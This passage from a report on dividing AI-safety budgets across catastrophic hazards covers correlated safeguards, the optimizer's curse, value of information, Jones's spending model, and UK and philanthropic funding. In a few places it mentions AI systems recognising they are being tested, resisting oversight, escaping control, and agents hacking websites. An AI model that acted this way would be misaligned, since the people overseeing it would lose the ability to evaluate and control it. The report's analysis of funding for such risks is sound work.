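So far each dollar has reduced one hazard, but many safeguards reduce several. Suppose that in the $60 million example, each extra million spent on preventing the theft of AI models would avoid 0.25 units of loss from A, 0.2 from B and 0.1 from C. The total is 0.55, more than the 0.46 available from other spending. But if a different official managed each hazard and counted only the losses avoided from that hazard, all three would reject the measure.

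A better method is to list possible measures, estimate each one's effect on every hazard, and add up the effects. The total can overstate a measure's benefit by counting the same loss twice. An attack on a power grid by an AI system that had escaped control might appear under both cyberattacks and loss of control, but preventing it would save the loss only once. A measure can also make another hazard worse. Restricting the most capable AI to a few licensed developers might reduce misuse but increase the danger that a small group gains too much power, so the funder should subtract the second effect from the first.

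### Safeguards that fail together

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, compares two common principles for spending a risk budget. One is to choose the set of activities that together bring the greatest benefit. The other is to score each activity, rank them, and fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Cox argues that these principles conflict when the activities have uncertain and correlated effects, as they often do in practice.

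Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a funder can afford two of three programmes to prevent it. Any programme that works will prevent the whole loss.

- **Programme 1** looks for dangerous behaviour in tests and has a 60% chance of working.
- **Programme 2** uses a different set of tests and has a 55% chance, but it works only if Programme 1 also works, because both fail if the AI system recognises that it is being tested.
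- **Programme 3** isolates the system from outside networks and has a 50% chance, whatever happens to the other two.

A funder following the ranking would choose Programmes 1 and 2, which have the highest scores. Together they have a 60% chance of preventing the catastrophe, no better than Programme 1 alone. Programmes 1 and 3 together have a chance of 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80%. Programme 3 is the better second choice, despite having the lowest score, because it can succeed when Programme 1 fails.

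Correlation can also matter when programmes address separate hazards. Suppose each of two programmes has an even chance of saving 1,000 lives. On average they will save 1,000 between them, whether or not their results are correlated. If they succeed or fail together, there is a 50% chance that they save nobody; if they are independent, the chance is 25%. A funder who cares only about the average can ignore this difference, but one who particularly wants to avoid achieving nothing should spread the money over programmes that depend on different assumptions.

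Cox says that scoring systems used in homeland security, environmental protection and information security generally ignore these correlations, so their recommendations are worse than they could be. He proposes portfolio optimisation instead, in which the funder chooses the whole set of programmes at once, as an investor does with shares. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, makes a related criticism of qualitative rankings and prefers simple quantitative models combined with managers' judgement.

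A computer can do the calculation easily, since even 20 programmes have only about a million possible combinations. Estimating the correlations is harder, and for AI safeguards there is almost no record to estimate them from. A funder can get part of the benefit without mathematics by asking, before each new grant, what would make it fail at the same time as the existing ones.

### The optimizer's curse

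Any funder who chooses the option with the best score should expect it to do worse than its score suggests. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. An option is more likely to rank first if its estimate is too high, so the winner's score tends to be an overestimate.

Suppose ten proposals would each save 20 lives, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. Most estimates will fall between 10 and 30, but the highest will be about 35 on average. A funder who picks that proposal will expect to save about 35 lives and will save 20. When options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the top estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Each additional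 proposal increases this error, but by less than the one before.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the option the funder chose with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, because the funder picked the highest estimate. Its true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best one. The best option's error averages zero, so on average the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

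The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the funder will pick the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate will be too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When the values are two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper reported much smaller overestimates, 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

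If all the estimates depend on the same forecast of when more capable AI will arrive, a mistake in that forecast will raise or lower them together. The mistake will have little effect on which option ranks first, but the funder may be badly wrong about the value of every option.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse does not mean the funder made a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one is still the best bet, although its estimated value is too high. But estimates of AI safety work vary in reliability, and an option with a very uncertain estimate is more likely to rank first by luck. A simple ranking will therefore favour the options people understand least.

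Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what similar options usually achieve, and to pull the unreliable ones further. Suppose programmes of a certain kind save 10 lives on average, and their true values have a standard deviation of 4. A well-studied programme has an estimate of 14 with an error of 2, and a speculative one has an estimate of 20 with an error of 8. Under normal distributions, the adjusted estimate is

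usual value + (estimate − usual value) × spread² / (spread² + error²)

The well-studied programme keeps 16/20 of its advantage over the usual value, which gives an adjusted value of 13.2. The speculative programme keeps 16/80 of its advantage, which gives 12, so it drops to second place.

Ben-Haim asks where a funder would get the numbers for this adjustment. This is a serious difficulty for AI safety because nobody has measured what a typical programme achieves, so the usual value and the spread would be guesses. The adjustment may also undervalue speculative research. If a few programmes achieve hundreds of times as much as the rest, an adjustment based on a normal distribution will discount a correct estimate for one of them as if it were an error.

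Another approach, also in Ben-Haim's notes, is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that can tolerate the largest error before it falls short. If the funder needs to save at least 10 lives, the well-studied programme's estimate can be wrong by two standard errors and the speculative programme's by only 1.25, so the funder should choose the well-studied one. If the target is 13 lives, the tolerances are 0.5 and about 0.9 standard errors, and the speculative programme is the safer choice. This method avoids guessing the usual value, but the funder has to choose a target, and in this example the preferred programme changes at 12 lives.

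### Paying to find out

When the best split is so uncertain, some of the budget may be better spent on researching the options. The value of information is the improvement a funder can expect from learning something before deciding.

Suppose a hazard has an expected loss of $100 million, and a funder can afford only one of two programmes. Exactly one of them works, and it would avoid the whole loss. The first has a 60% chance of being the one that works, and the second has 40%. Without more information, the funder should choose the first, which avoids $60 million on average. If a study could identify the working programme with certainty, the funder would avoid the full $100 million, so the study is worth up to $40 million.

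Real studies are sometimes wrong. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever programme works, lets the funder avoid $80 million on average and is worth up to $20 million. One that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the evidence it provides is never strong enough to make the second programme a better bet than the first, so the funder would make the same choice without it.

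The study is also worth less if the funder could pay for both programmes. If each costs $10 million, funding both guarantees success for $20 million. Knowing which one works would save the cost of the other, so the answer is worth at most $10 million. Delay also reduces its value. In the original case, if a tenth of the loss would occur while the study was running, a conclusive answer would be worth only $30 million.

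In the earlier $60 million example, the funder might think that *k* for hazard A is equally likely to be 50 or 400. The best plan without further information gives A about $30 million and avoids 61 units of loss on average. If the funder knew the true value before deciding, the average would be 65. The funder could spend up to about $6 million on finding out and be no worse off, so guessing tractability is, on average, as bad as losing about a tenth of the budget.

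The same reasoning suggests avoiding research that could not change the budget. For example, a more precise estimate of the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic has no value for the budget if every plausible figure would lead to the same split. Before commissioning a study, a funder should write down what result would change the allocation and how likely that result is.

### Why large catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

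Equalising marginal returns assumes that spending on one hazard doesn't change the value of money elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for $60 million, but it fails for spending large enough to make a whole society noticeably poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government could then be wrong to avert all the catastrophes that individually pass a cost-benefit test.

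They measure benefits by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that people would give up, now and for ever, to avert a catastrophe. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless the government prevents them, and each would halve consumption. People would give up 40% of consumption to avert one of them, but only 60% to avert both. If averting each one costs 35% of consumption, each is worth averting on its own. But welfare in the example is −5 if the government averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one, and −4.73 if it averts both, where less negative is better. The government should therefore avert exactly one, because after paying for the first, people are so much poorer that another 35% cut would hurt more than the second catastrophe.

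The threat of other catastrophes also makes averting any given one more valuable. People would give up 40% to avert one of the two when both threaten, but 33% if it were the only threat. When both threaten, people expect to be poorer in the future, so each further loss would hurt more.

Martin and Pindyck summarise their rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". After converting the benefit *B* and cost *K* of averting each catastrophe into units of welfare, the government should choose the set that maximises

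(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

Because of this, dealing with the worst catastrophe first can be a mistake. In one of their examples, the first catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Averting only the first scores 2/1.5, or 1.33, the highest score for a single catastrophe. Averting one of the others as well raises the score to 1.39, but averting all three lowers it to 1.37, so a government that chose one catastrophe at a time would stop at two. Averting only the two smaller ones scores higher, at 2.2/1.5625, or 1.41, but the government can find this answer only by comparing combinations.

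They also applied the rule to seven real hazards, using figures they call rough. The answer depends on risk aversion, a number that expresses how much more a loss hurts people who are already poor:

| Catastrophe | Cost (% of consumption) | Willingness to pay, lower risk aversion (%) | Avert? | Willingness to pay, higher risk aversion (%) | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large viral epidemic | 2 | 15.9 | yes | 30.9 | yes |
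| Climate catastrophe | 4 | 4.8 | no | 18.0 | yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3 | 8.6 | yes | 14.1 | yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3 | 4.7 | yes | 7.9 | no |
| Floods | 2 | 6.1 | yes | 9.6 | yes |
| Storms | 2 | 5.1 | yes | 8.2 | no |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1.1 | no | 2.0 | no |

The benefit exceeds the cost in every row, but in neither case should the government avert all seven. Bioterrorism and the climate catastrophe swap places when risk aversion rises, because more risk-averse people care more about enormous losses. In the model, the climate catastrophe is rare and enormous, while bioterrorist attacks are more frequent and less damaging. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability and cost and still choose to avert different hazards. AI is not on the list, but most of the harms discussed under AI catastrophe would be rare and enormous, so their priority would probably depend on risk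 aversion similarly.

The model can treat two catastrophes averted by one policy as a single catastrophe with a combined rate. It can also handle partial protection. If each further cut in a risk costs about as much as the last, the best plan is generally to avert some catastrophes fully and ignore others, with at most one partly averted. In the $60 million example, further cuts become more expensive, so the best plan spreads the money across all three hazards.

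Martin and Pindyck assume that catastrophes are independent, can happen repeatedly, and occur at constant rates. None of these assumptions suits AI well. Their main point also does not apply to a single foundation's grants, because ordinary cost-benefit reasoning works when projects are few and small compared with the economy. It matters for a government considering spending several per cent of national income on AI safety, which some economists have proposed.

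### How much to spend in total

A budget should grow until the last million dollars avoids losses worth a million. In the three-hazard example, the last million of the $60 million budget avoids about 0.46 units of loss. The budget is therefore too small if the funder values avoiding a unit at more than about $2.2 million, as it clearly would if a unit were a thousand deaths.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this kind of reasoning to human extinction. He starts with the value of roughly $10 million that US government agencies assign to a life when they set safety policies. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. He also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States responded to the pandemic with changes in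 behaviour that cost about 4% of GDP. Jones accepts that the comparison is limited, partly because the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4% was the right amount.

His model has one chance of extinction, at the end of a decade in which society can spend money to reduce it. The main case assumes:

- a 1% risk if nobody spends anything;
- that money can remove at most half of that risk;
- that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
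- a value of life equal to 180 years of average consumption;
- no value for future generations.

As spending rises, the risk falls along the same kind of curve as in the $60 million example, except that it levels off at the part money cannot remove. In the model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That share drops to 8.3% if the initial risk is half as large, or to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people give some weight to one future generation.

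Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

The figures in the March 2025 working paper have a problem. Jones puts the value of removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, so the cost is several times the benefit. The model appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when it calculates what people give up.

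Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect in the equations as dividing the risk by ten. The best amount to spend would then be 15.8% of GDP for an extinction risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%. For the original 1% risk, it would be zero, because even the first dollar would return only about 42 cents. The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are also too high.

Large spending could still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those figures and the rest of the model still gets a very large budget, but using the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 in the same model gives a budget of zero. The corrected total therefore depends on the unsettled dispute between experts and forecasters.

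It also depends on tractability, for which Jones had to assume the numbers. Nobody has tested whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or measured how much of the risk is removable. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones does not claim to know exactly the right amount to spend. His model also can't show how to split the total between deliberate misuse and loss of control, because it combines them in one probability. If a government did spend 8% or 16% of GDP on AI risk, then by Martin and Pindyck's argument it would have to reconsider its spending on pandemics and nuclear war at the same time.

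Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* argues more broadly, without relying on Jones's model, that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on catastrophic risk, even without considering the interests of people in the distant future. At $10 million a life, a programme that costs $1 billion breaks even if it prevents 100 expected deaths. In the United States, which has about 340 million people, it would only have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. Some early work on a neglected hazard could easily achieve that, but no existing method can measure such a small reduction, so a funder could not distinguish a programme that achieved it from one that achieved nothing.

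## How safety money is divided in practice

To divide money by marginal risk reduction, a funder has to estimate how much each extra million would reduce each risk. Funders publish some of their spending totals, but give less detail about which hazards the money goes to and rarely say how much risk they expect it to remove.

### Public money in the UK

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models and funds research on making them safer. It has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to the science and technology department's annual report for the year to March (DSIT, 2026). The institute's budget for that year was £66 million. In October 2025, the department planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025).

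A year later the government changed this plan. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not say over how many years. The institute's budget will triple to £180 million if it spends all the money in one year, or rise by two-thirds to £100 million a year if it spreads the money over three years.

The October 2026 Budget also paid for work on particular hazards:

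| Purpose | New money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £165 million | 36% |
| Cyber defence | £130 million | 29% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 26% |
| Incidents caused by AI agents | £40 million | 9% |

The first three amounts add up to £415 million, the total for AI security in techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The fourth, from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), is for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The table leaves out the £154 million that Professional Security also lists for strengthening cyber defences, because it may overlap with the £130 million.

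Some of the money in the table covers more than one hazard, so the table does not show how much the government spends on each AI catastrophe. Most of the biosecurity money will pay for detecting outbreaks and developing medical treatments, which would help against a natural pandemic as well as an AI-assisted attack. The AI Security Institute works on several hazards, so loss of control gets up to £40 million plus an unknown share of the institute's £120 million.

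The biosecurity money includes £100 million from the government for a new laboratory, which will also receive up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* described the laboratory as backed by up to £200 million from the two companies, which could suggest that they are paying most of the cost. The credits let the laboratory use the companies' models but can't pay for scientists or equipment, so they shouldn't be added to the government's £100 million.

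The institute also gives research grants through the Alignment Project, which it leads and which the UK government launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for 60 projects, or about £450,000 each, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely.

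All this money is for loss of control and related problems. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or design systems that do not attempt them. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports a separate £5 million Challenge Fund that covers more subjects, including misuse.

Other public spending is harder to count. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency helps fund the Alignment Project, but the £184 million that DSIT allocated to the agency for 2025/26 covers research in many fields. The Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes also support the project, which does not publish their contributions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of a standards agency and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so calculating a worldwide total would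 require separating their safety spending from the budgets of those larger bodies.

### Philanthropists and developers

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals:

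| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of that money will reach organisations over several years.

Coefficient Giving does not divide the AI safety total by hazard, but its largest grants give some indication of the split. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will work on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the harm an AI system could do if alignment fails. Both organisations mainly address loss of control, and together they are due to receive more than Coefficient Giving had committed to all its biosecurity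 work by that point in the year. Another $68 million over three years will go to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and does not address any one hazard.

Figures for other funders are less reliable. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest, takes some amounts from announcements and guesses others. It cites a staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, as saying that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025. It reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. But the digest puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, 14% above the funder's own figure, and estimates Longview's 2026 total by doubling half a year's growth. By its own account, it also lists some money twice, because one funder may give to another.

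Despite these uncertainties, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) clearly provides much of the charitable money. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a 2024 summary of more than 25 conversations with people in the field, argued that an independent foundation with $1 billion might be worth several times as much as the same money added to Open Philanthropy, because its staff could notice good projects that the larger funder had missed. A reader objected that the new foundation would have to consistently find much better grants, and that the larger funder would adjust its own giving. Both objections seem right, but if Coefficient Giving underestimates a hazard, few other charitable funders could make up the difference.

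AI developers may spend more than any of these funders, but they have disclosed few monetary figures. One is OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project.

### Scoring importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving describes its goal as progress on "the most important and neglected problems" in AI and biological risk. These words belong to a common way of choosing between charitable causes, which scores each problem by importance, neglectedness and tractability. The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised a version in which the three factors multiply:

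good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources per extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. A neglected problem scores higher because an extra dollar increases spending by a larger percentage when little is already being spent.

Suppose hazard A has 1,000 expected deaths and $500 million of spending a year, while hazard B has 300 expected deaths and $50 million of spending. A funder thinks that 1% more money would prevent 0.05% of the deaths from A or 0.1% of the deaths from B. Spending $5 million more on A would then save 0.5 lives, or 0.1 per million dollars. Spending $0.5 million more on B would save 0.3 lives, or 0.6 per million dollars. The funder should give the next million to B.

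The percentages in the formula cancel, leaving the benefit of the next dollar, which is the same as marginal risk reduction. Splitting it into three questions is still useful because a funder can often look up current spending and roughly estimate the size of the hazard. Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate, and for AI hazards it is usually a guess.

Neglectedness can also be misleading, because it depends on whose spending is counted. Suppose the $50 million for hazard B covers only charities, and governments spend another $450 million on it. If the funder keeps the same estimate of tractability, an extra 1% would then cost $5 million and still save 0.3 lives. The return would fall to 0.06 lives per million dollars, lower than for hazard A. This problem arises in biosecurity, where governments buy vaccines and monitor outbreaks for reasons unrelated to AI.

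The formula also implies that a funder should become more selective when its spending grows rapidly. Coefficient Giving's annual AI safety commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If it were the only funder, and if each 1% increase in resources still solved the same share of the problem, the next dollar in 2026 would do about a sixth as much good as in 2024. Coefficient Giving says it is giving more because very powerful AI may arrive sooner, it has found more good proposals, and organisations need time to grow before more donors arrive. Those could be good enough reasons, but its announcement doesn't include scores that would let outsiders check.

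### The S-process

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, several advisers, called recommenders, assess applications for funding. According to the fund, each recommender reads the applications and draws a curve for each one, showing how the value of the next dollar falls as the applicant receives more. The recommenders discuss the applications and can revise their curves. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money to entrust to each one's judgement.

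A computer then allocates the money in small steps. At each step, it picks the recommender whom the donor most wants to trust with the next amount, and assigns that amount to the application this recommender values most, given what the applicant has already been allocated. The donor can adjust the result before making the grants.

Here is an invented example with two recommenders, Dana and Eli, whom the donor trusts equally. They have $400,000 to divide between a project on concentration of power and a project to build a cyber benchmark. The table shows the value they put on each successive $100,000:

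| | Dana: power | Dana: benchmark | Eli: power | Eli: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The computer alternates between Dana and Eli. Dana's first $100,000 goes to the project on power, which she values at 9, and Eli's goes to the benchmark. Dana now values another $100,000 at 6 for the power project and 4 for the benchmark, so her second $100,000 also goes to the power project. Eli chooses the benchmark again, and each project ends up with $200,000. If the donor had averaged their values instead, the benchmark would have received $300,000 and the power project $100,000.

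The S-process therefore favours projects that at least one recommender strongly supports over projects that everyone mildly likes. This can direct money to work on a hazard that most experts overlook. It also makes the optimizer's curse worse, because a project can get money when a single recommender overestimates it. If six recommenders judge a project with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate will be about 1.3 standard deviations too high on average. Discussion can correct some of these errors, but it can also persuade a recommender to abandon a correct minority view.

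The S-process is much more useful for setting a budget than a ranking is, because the recommenders have to say when an applicant has enough money. But it can only be used to divide money among the applications that arrive, and the values on the curves are still opinions.

### Surveys and consensus on research priorities

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, surveyed experts about research areas instead of hazards. For its *Expert Survey* (2025), 53 specialists assessed 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The institute asked how much solving the problems in each area would reduce severe harm (importance) and how much progress additional investment would bring (tractability), and combined the answers into a ranking. Tests of dangerous abilities, including those relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks, ranked high.

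The survey is more useful for setting a budget than a ranking of hazards would be, because it asked about the effect of additional money. But it had few experts for so many areas. If each expert had rated 20 areas, an average area would have had about ten raters. With a standard deviation of one point on a five-point scale, the difference between two areas' average ratings would have a standard error of about 0.45 points. The order of neighbouring areas in the ranking would then mean very little, though areas near the top would probably still be better choices for funding than those near the bottom. The experts also work in the field they were assessing, and may think that money for their own kind of research would achieve more.

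*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a different purpose, which is to set out what scientists broadly agree on. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the conference behind it, including staff from AI developers, universities and government institutes. The writers revised the draft in response to their comments. They identify three priorities as critical after the events of the past year:

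- preventing misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, and making society better able to withstand it;
- making open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, safer, since they are only about three to 12 months behind the best models;
- developing tests and controls that still work when AI systems resist oversight or recognise that someone is testing them.

The document then lists urgent research for seven policy areas, including biological and chemical security, cyber misuse and loss of control. The research listed for biological security ranges from uplift studies to screening orders for synthetic DNA. Neither the executive summary nor this list ranks the priorities or assigns them budgets. A funder can use them to find worthwhile projects, but not to decide whether DNA screening should get more money than tests for loss of control.

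In one passage on tractability, the writers consider the science fairly mature for child safety and image-based abuse, and say the main obstacle now is a lack of standards, adoption and safeguards that are hard to remove. They also think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, some hazards need laws or engineers more than research grants, and a list of research priorities would direct money for those hazards to the wrong kind of work.

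None of the document's seven areas is concentration of power, partly because it covers only technical research and much of the work on that hazard concerns law and politics. Priorities chosen by consensus also tend to be ones that nobody strongly opposes, and companies and governments are unlikely to agree easily on how to limit their own power.

### The US homeland security grants

After the attacks of September 2001, the US government divided money among states and cities to protect them from terrorism, a hazard with very few large losses on record. At first, it guaranteed each state at least 0.75% of the main state grants, which committed 37.5% of the money to the 50 states regardless of their risk. Congress halved this minimum in 2007.

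By then the Department of Homeland Security was dividing the rest with a risk formula based on threat (how likely an attack is), vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and consequence (how much harm it would do). The US Government Accountability Office examined the formula in *Homeland Security* (2008). Threat counted for 20% of the score. Most of the remainder depended on consequence, with population alone counting for 40% of the score. The department gave every state and city the same vulnerability score, so vulnerability had no effect on who got the money. A city that used its grant to become much harder to attack would have kept the same score.

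The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* in 2010. Its committee considered the framework of threat, vulnerability and consequence sound, but found serious faults in how the department used it. The committee concluded that only the analysis of natural disasters was good enough to support decisions, and that nobody had adequately tested the validity and reliability of the other methods. It recommended that outside experts review the formula for FEMA's grants and that FEMA be open about how heavily the allocations depended on population.

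The committee rejected estimating terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, because the three are not independent when attackers adapt. Suppose terrorists will attack either site A, with probability 0.8, or site B, with probability 0.2, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. A successful attack causes a loss of 100 at A and 90 at B. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 90, or 49.

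The government then pays for guards who halve the chance of success at A. With the old threat and the new vulnerability, the expected loss is 29, so the guards seem to reduce it by 20. But the terrorists notice the guards and now choose B with probability 0.8. The expected loss becomes 0.2 × 0.25 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 90, or 41, so the guards have reduced it by only 8. To get the right answer, an analyst has to estimate how the threat at each site depends on its protection.

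AI misuse has the same problem, since attackers blocked by one developer's safeguards can switch to another model. The American formula also shows that a budget can appear to follow risk while mostly following something easy to count. Population was a reasonable proxy for the harm a terrorist attack might do, but no equally simple measure exists for AI hazards.

### What the money follows

UK spending partly matches the published rankings. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks, along with dangerous capabilities, among the five most severe AI risks, and the 2026 Budget gave most of its AI security money to biosecurity and cyber defence. But the experts gave almost identical scores to competitive dynamics and power centralisation, and the government's package lists neither as a purpose. The ranking can't easily explain why the government treated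 risks 0.02 points apart so differently.

The timing also suggests that rankings had little influence on the AI Security Institute's budget. In October 2025 the government planned to hold it at £60 million a year. Twelve months later the government added £120 million, although the national register published in between still had no separate score for AI. In those twelve months, AI systems had become more capable and had caused several security incidents. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in one of them an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The technology industry, including techUK by its own account, was also lobbying for more money for the institute.

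The £40 million unit has the clearest connection to recent events, because it is solely for incidents involving AI agents. The connection is weaker for the cyber defence money. Websites began shutting down on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and LBC reports that 32 government services went offline during the response. The government announced the package only two days after the shutdowns began, so the disruption probably came too late to affect most of the amounts.

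Some hazards get nothing from a particular budget because they fall outside the funder's remit. In 2025 the government told the AI Security Institute to concentrate on security, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. Applicants to the Challenge Fund must propose research within the institute's remit. A study of how a government might use AI to escape democratic checks would fit awkwardly, however highly experts ranked the danger.

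Private funders have no such limits, but they need staff to assess grants and people to do the funded work. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it achieves. A funder with plenty of money and few staff may do best by choosing grants that remove the most risk per hour of assessment. Suppose a $50 million grant takes 100 hours to assess and removes 50 units of risk, while a $1 million grant takes 50 hours and removes two units. The small grant removes twice as much risk per dollar, but the large one removes 12.5 times as much per hour. Such a funder should choose the large grant, so hazards that already have large, trusted organisations will get more money.

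Coefficient Giving has moved toward larger grants and quicker approval. Most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute to involve mathematicians in AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It also intends to keep working on neglected problems that take more staff time, and has offered to fund people who start new organisations. If these efforts succeed, work on hazards that have few experts today could absorb more money later.

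Recent incidents explain much less of Coefficient Giving's spending than of the UK government's. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments doubled in 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its biosecurity commitments grew at almost the same rate. For every dollar it committed to biosecurity, it committed about $5.60 to AI safety in 2024 and $5.40 in 2025. The ratio may have stayed stable because its view of the two fields did not change, or because both teams expanded as fast as they could hire.

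The evidence that funders favour hazards that are easy to measure is less direct. The AI Security Institute specialises in testing models, and Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI will pay for more benchmarks. Funders might spend money this way because they are neglecting hazards that are hard to measure, or because they agree with the experts in the 2025 survey that better tests are a promising investment.

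The gap between concern and identifiable spending is widest for concentration of power. The 2024 summary of the field already called it plausible that the community paid too much attention to misalignment compared with misuse and concentration of power. One reader replied that most measures against concentration would do more harm than good, because they would spread dangerous technology to more people. A funder who accepts that argument could rank the hazard first and still fund no work on it. Funders who disagree would need to find people able to work on the problem, and would have little feedback on whether they were succeeding. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe this lack of feedback as a difficulty for the whole field, because some of the harms it aims to prevent may only appear in the future.

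## Whether such rankings are reliable enough to steer spending

Funders follow published rankings only loosely, which may be sensible if the rankings are often wrong. Nobody can check the AI rankings yet, because no AI catastrophe has happened. But events have tested official risk estimates for pandemics, space flight and nuclear power, and the records show what went wrong in each case. An estimate can give the wrong probability, describe the wrong scenario, or be right and still change nothing, and better forecasting would fix only the first of these problems.

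### The UK's pandemic ranking before Covid-19

In its 2010 register, the UK government ranked pandemic disease as the highest risk. The 2009 swine flu had been milder than the scenario officials planned for, but they kept the ranking because a mild pandemic does not mean the next will be mild. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* later reported that experts agreed another influenza pandemic was highly probable.

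The Cabinet Office's risk register treated emerging infectious diseases separately, and the Cabinet Office counted more than 30 new or newly recognised infections in 25 years. Yet the last edition before Covid-19, the *National Risk Register Of Civil Emergencies* (2017), put the possible toll of an emerging disease at up to 100 deaths, according to Ord (2021) in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach*. A planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) suggests why the figure was so low. Planners expected doctors to notice a cluster of similar illnesses and stop the spread with infection control. They judged that MERS, a coronavirus, posed a low risk to the wider UK because it had rarely spread beyond close contacts and health workers. They also acknowledged that a new airborne disease could spread much further.

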